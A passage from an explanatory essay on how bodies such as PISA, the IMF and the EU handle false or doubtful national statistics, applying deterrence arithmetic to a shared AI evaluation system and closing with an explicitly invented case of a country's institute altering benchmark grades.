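- The sample normally needs at least 150 schools and, for the main computer-based test, 6,300 pupils.

In PISA, a contractor usually draws the sample of schools, so a government cannot simply pick its best ones. Technical experts review each country's data and recommend how to treat the data. The PISA Governing Board, made up of government representatives, discusses anomalous data with the country concerned and makes the final decision. A country can withdraw its data, but only before it sees any other country's, so it cannot base that choice on whether it ranks below its neighbours.

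| Round | Country or region | Problem | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Argentina | The list of schools left out part of the pupil population | Left out of the main comparison, except for the city of Buenos Aires |
| 2015 | Kazakhstan | Markers were too lenient | Left out of the main comparison |
| 2015 | Malaysia | Only 51% of the schools first sampled took part | Left out of the main comparison |
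| 2018 | Vietnam | Pupils' answers did not fit the international scale well enough | Left out of the main comparison |
| 2018 | Spain | Some pupils rushed through part of the reading test | Reading scores held back until 2020 |
| 2018 | Hong Kong, Netherlands, Portugal, United States | Missed a sampling standard | Kept, with a flag |
| 2025 | Albania, Canada, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, United States | Missed one or more sampling standards | Kept, with a flag |
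| 2025 | Catalonia, a region of Spain | Excluded 23.2% of sampled pupils | Results not comparable with other places or years |

None of these problems proves that a government cheated. The six countries in OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* are marked with an asterisk to show that their results may be less certain or even biased.

Catalonia shows why exclusions matter. It scored 502 in science, up from 477 in 2022 and above the OECD average of 482, according to Catalan News' *PISA tests*. Suppose the excluded pupils would have averaged 400. The average for everyone would then have been

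0.768 × 502 + 0.232 × 400 ≈ 478,

and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. The Catalan education department blamed a "technical incident" and opened proceedings to find out what had happened, according to Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026).

The OECD was less strict in the 2022 round, when 15 countries and regions exceeded the exclusion limit and it kept them all with warnings because of the pandemic, according to Ara's *PISA Report*. None of them had excluded nearly as many pupils as Catalonia later did. But a flag has little force if a country can receive one every round, and the Netherlands and the United States were flagged in both 2018 and 2025. A shared AI system could include a flagged figure in the ranking once, then leave out the next one if the same fault recurs.

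### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's government took control of its statistics institute, INDEC, in January 2007. For years afterwards, INDEC published inflation rates that few economists believed. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used software to record the prices on supermarket websites every day between October 2007 and March 2011, then combined them using the official weight for each type of product where possible.

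| Country | Average yearly inflation, online prices | Average yearly inflation, comparable official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |

Online prices closely matched official inflation in Chile and Venezuela, and also tracked it in Brazil and Colombia, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina. The data covered only food and household goods, mostly from one supermarket chain in each country, but Cavallo found a similar gap in Argentina using prices from a second, very different shop.

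The false inflation rate distorted other statistics too. Cavallo estimated that correcting it would raise Argentina's poverty rate in early 2011 from 9.9% to 25.9%. The false rate also saved the government money, because payments on some of its bonds rose with official inflation. An economist quoted by MercoPress (2008) put the saving at about $500 million in 2007, although investors responded by charging Argentina more to borrow.

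The Economist prints a page of official statistics every week. It added a warning footnote to Argentina's figures in 2010 and dropped the country's official inflation rate in February 2012, as its article *Don't lie to me, Argentina* (2012) explains. It replaced the rate with a figure from PriceStats, an American company that used online prices. The newspaper had considered using data from Argentina's provincial statistics offices but feared that the government would put pressure on them. The government had already used fines and threats of prosecution to stop independent economists from publishing their own estimates. The newspaper said it would return to official figures once independent statisticians ran INDEC, the national statistics office, without interference.

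The IMF moved more slowly, finding Argentina in breach in July 2011 and issuing a statement of concern in September 2012. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina and demanded that it fix its inflation and GDP data by 29 September, according to IMF (2013). The IMF had never before censured a member for such a breach, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. Argentina's economy minister called the decision a "double standard", according to Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method*.

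The IMF then set further deadlines instead of moving to harsher penalties. In June 2015 it found material progress but not full compliance. It lifted the censure on 9 November 2016 after judging that both sets of data met its requirements, and its managing director credited Argentina's new administration (IMF, 2016). The censure may have helped by specifying what a willing government had to fix, but the change of government probably mattered more. The Economist resumed printing the official inflation rate in May 2017 (*Argentina's new, honest inflation statistics*, 2017).

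A newspaper can drop a figure without a vote or an appeal, and this one warned its readers long before the IMF finished its procedure. A body that compiles data could also warn readers early by letting its experts publish an outside estimate quickly, while its members take longer to decide on penalties.

Distrust of a country's statistics can persist after the country has corrected them. In February 2026 Argentina shelved an updated inflation index that would have given more weight to utility bills, which were expected to rise. Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (2026) reported that the decision revived memories of the earlier tampering. Keeping an outdated method is much less serious than publishing false prices, but a government with a clean record would probably face less suspicion for it.

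### Fines over Valencia and Salzburg

After Greece's misreporting, the EU gave itself the power to fine euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt, either intentionally or through serious negligence. The European Commission investigates and must let the country respond. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, can then fine the country up to 0.2% of its GDP. The country can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

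Spain was the first country to receive such a fine. In March 2012 it reported deficits that left out €4.5 billion of regional spending, including €1.9 billion from Valencia. Spain reported the error itself seven weeks later. Valencia's audit office had approved accounts that omitted some health spending, despite yearly warnings from the region's court of auditors.

Austria's fine concerned the state of Salzburg, where a budget office concealed financial transactions and three public bodies failed to supervise it properly. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018), Austria's statistics office knew by December 2012 that Salzburg's accounts might be wrong but did not tell Eurostat for ten months. In both cases the EU found serious negligence, not intent to deceive it.

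| | Valencia | Salzburg |
|---|---|---|
| Amount misreported | €1,893 million of deficit over four years | €1,192 million of debt |
| Starting point for the fine (5%) | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Final fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| Fine as a share of the amount misreported | 1.0% | 2.25% |
| Date of the fine | July 2015 | May 2018 |

The Council reduced both fines, partly because the countries had cooperated. Spain still appealed, arguing that its data were provisional, that only one region was at fault and that it had reported the error itself. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017), the judges replied that cooperation could reduce a fine but could not undo the negligence. This is reasonable, but the reduction for reporting an error has to be large, or the next country may not report its own.

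Spain also wanted the fine to depend only on the worst year, when Valencia left out €862 million. The court counted all four years, because a fine based on one year would be neither proportionate nor a deterrent. Under Spain's reading, a government that had hidden €862 million in one year could have hidden as much in each of the other three without increasing the fine.

### When a penalty deters

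Suppose a state gains *G* if its manipulation goes undetected and loses *L* if it is caught, both compared with honest reporting. If the detection probability is *p*, the state can expect to gain

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which happens when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| Loss if caught | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | More than 80% |
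| Equal to the gain | More than 50% |
| Four times the gain | More than 20% |
| Nine times the gain | More than 10% |

The condition assumes that detection always leads to the penalty and that a caught state gets nothing from the false figure. Neither assumption held in Argentina's case. Outsiders spotted the problem early, but the IMF took years to act, and the government meanwhile saved money on its bonds. If a compiling body detects 90% of false figures but penalises only one in ten of those, the probability that a false figure is penalised is 9%. If a state also keeps its gain after being caught, *p* must exceed *G* ÷ *L* for cheating to bring an expected loss. A penalty equal to the gain can then never achieve this, and one four times as large requires a probability above 25%.

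The size of a fine matters just as much. Suppose a government values hiding €100 of deficit at €2. At the EU's starting rate of 5%, the probability of detection must exceed 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 29%, for the fine to deter it. At the 1% that Spain paid, the probability must exceed 67%.

If the worst penalty is removal, *L* cannot exceed what membership is worth to the state. A state that values a better rank at 30 and membership at 10 will cheat unless the detection probability exceeds 75%. Adding a fine of 100 would not lower that threshold if the state could leave without paying. EU fines are easier to collect because membership is worth far more to Spain or Austria than a fine of about €19 million or €27 million.

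A country with the best AI models may have the least to lose by leaving a shared system, which is a serious problem. The system could make membership more valuable by offering things that a state cannot easily get alone, such as early warnings of dangerous flaws, other countries' private test questions, or a say in how everyone's models are tested. Even honest states may refuse to join if penalties are so large that one mistaken accusation could ruin them.

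### What removal costs

Removing a false figure can benefit the state that submitted it. If readers assume that a country with no score is about average, a state with a low true score does better by having a false figure deleted than by reporting the truth. Even certain detection would not deter it, because it gains even when caught. The compiling body should therefore print the reason for the removal where the figure would have appeared, along with an outside estimate if it can.

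Removal can also punish countries for weak capacity as if they had committed fraud. A country with a new AI institute may be unable to reproduce its own score because it kept poor records. The IMF's approach is fairer, because a member that lacks capacity has not broken the rules but must work to improve (IMF, 2024). A shared AI evaluation system could leave such a country's score out of the ranking without blaming it, offer training and set a date for another attempt. If the country repeatedly refused the training, lack of capacity would be a weaker excuse.

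The third drawback is that a penalised state may leave, and its data may matter more than any other member's. If a country with 40% of the world's compute left, the remaining members' total would cover only the other 60%. The body compiling the data would therefore be tempted to treat that country leniently. The IMF's guidance note cites evaluators who found that staff had rated members' data too favourably, partly for fear of damaging relations with governments.

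But publishing figures known to be unreliable also does harm. Argentina's false inflation rate cheated bondholders and hid much of the country's poverty. A false AI safety score could persuade a hospital to buy a dangerous system, or a regulator to leave one alone. It would also push honest countries down the ranking and give them a reason to cheat.

These problems are easier to avoid if the compiling body handles a member's data separately from its privileges. It can remove a false score from the ranking immediately, keep the original in a public archive and continue testing any models it can access. If the state deserves a penalty, the other members can suspend its vote or its access to private test questions while still requiring it to report.

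### An invented case, from first query to readmission

The country and events in this case are invented. Norland's AI institute reports that the country's leading open-weight model solved 312 of 400 programming tasks, or 78%. The compiling body downloads the model, repeats the test and gets 61%.

**Query and footnote.** If chance affects each task independently, the probability that two honest runs of this test differ by more than 7 points is below 5%. The compiling body states in a footnote that it is checking the score, and gives Norland 30 days to supply its settings and transcripts. Norland replies that it allowed the model more time, but sends only 250 transcripts and says a disk failure destroyed the other 150.

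The compiling body repeats the test with Norland's settings and gets 65%. The extra time explains 4 points of the gap but leaves 13 unexplained. In the second month, an expert panel replaces the 78% with 65%, marked as an outside estimate. The panel does not accuse Norland of cheating, because disks do fail and the institute is new.

In the fourth month, independent auditors find a backup of the missing transcripts at the company that hosts the institute's computers. The backup shows that the model originally solved 264 tasks, or 66%. Someone later changed 48 failures to successes, all in the 150 missing transcripts.

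**Reply and correction.** Norland argues that the grading program wrongly failed some good answers. The panel regrades all 48 answers and agrees about 5, but the other 43 are plainly wrong. The corrected score is 269 out of 400, or 67%. Without the right to reply, Norland would have lost credit for 5 tasks that its model had solved.

**Suspension and appeal.** The auditors cannot establish who ordered the changes, but the rules make each member responsible for its own institute, much as the sports court held Russia's anti-doping agency liable for data that others had altered. In the eighth month, the other members suspend Norland's vote and its access to private test questions for a year. Norland appeals, and outside arbitrators uphold the finding but cut the suspension to nine months because Norland had let the auditors see the backup. The compiling body keeps testing Norland's models and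 publishing the results throughout.

**Readmission.** The members listed their conditions for readmission when they suspended Norland. The institute must send a copy of every transcript abroad on the day of the test, assign grading to staff who do not report to the model's developer, and submit two scores that the compiling body can reproduce to within 7 points. The institute reports 70% and then 71%, and the compiling body gets 68% and 72%. Norland regains its rights in the seventeenth month, but it faces extra audits for the next two years and the footnote on its old score stays.

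The members also need to ask whether their rules would deter future cheating. Suppose Norland gained 30 from the better rank and lost 20 from the suspension. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 60% to deter it, but the compiling body had been repeating only a quarter of its members' tests. With so few checks, the penalty would have to exceed 90, which is probably more than membership is worth to Norland. Repeating the test on every open-weight model would be more effective than a harsher punishment.

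If Norland's model had been closed, the compiling body could not have repeated the test without the developer's permission. If Norland had also refused the audit, nobody would have found the 48 altered grades. The members could still have suspended Norland for breaking its promise to accept audits, and the compiling body could have removed the score as unverified, but they could not fairly have said that Norland had falsified it.
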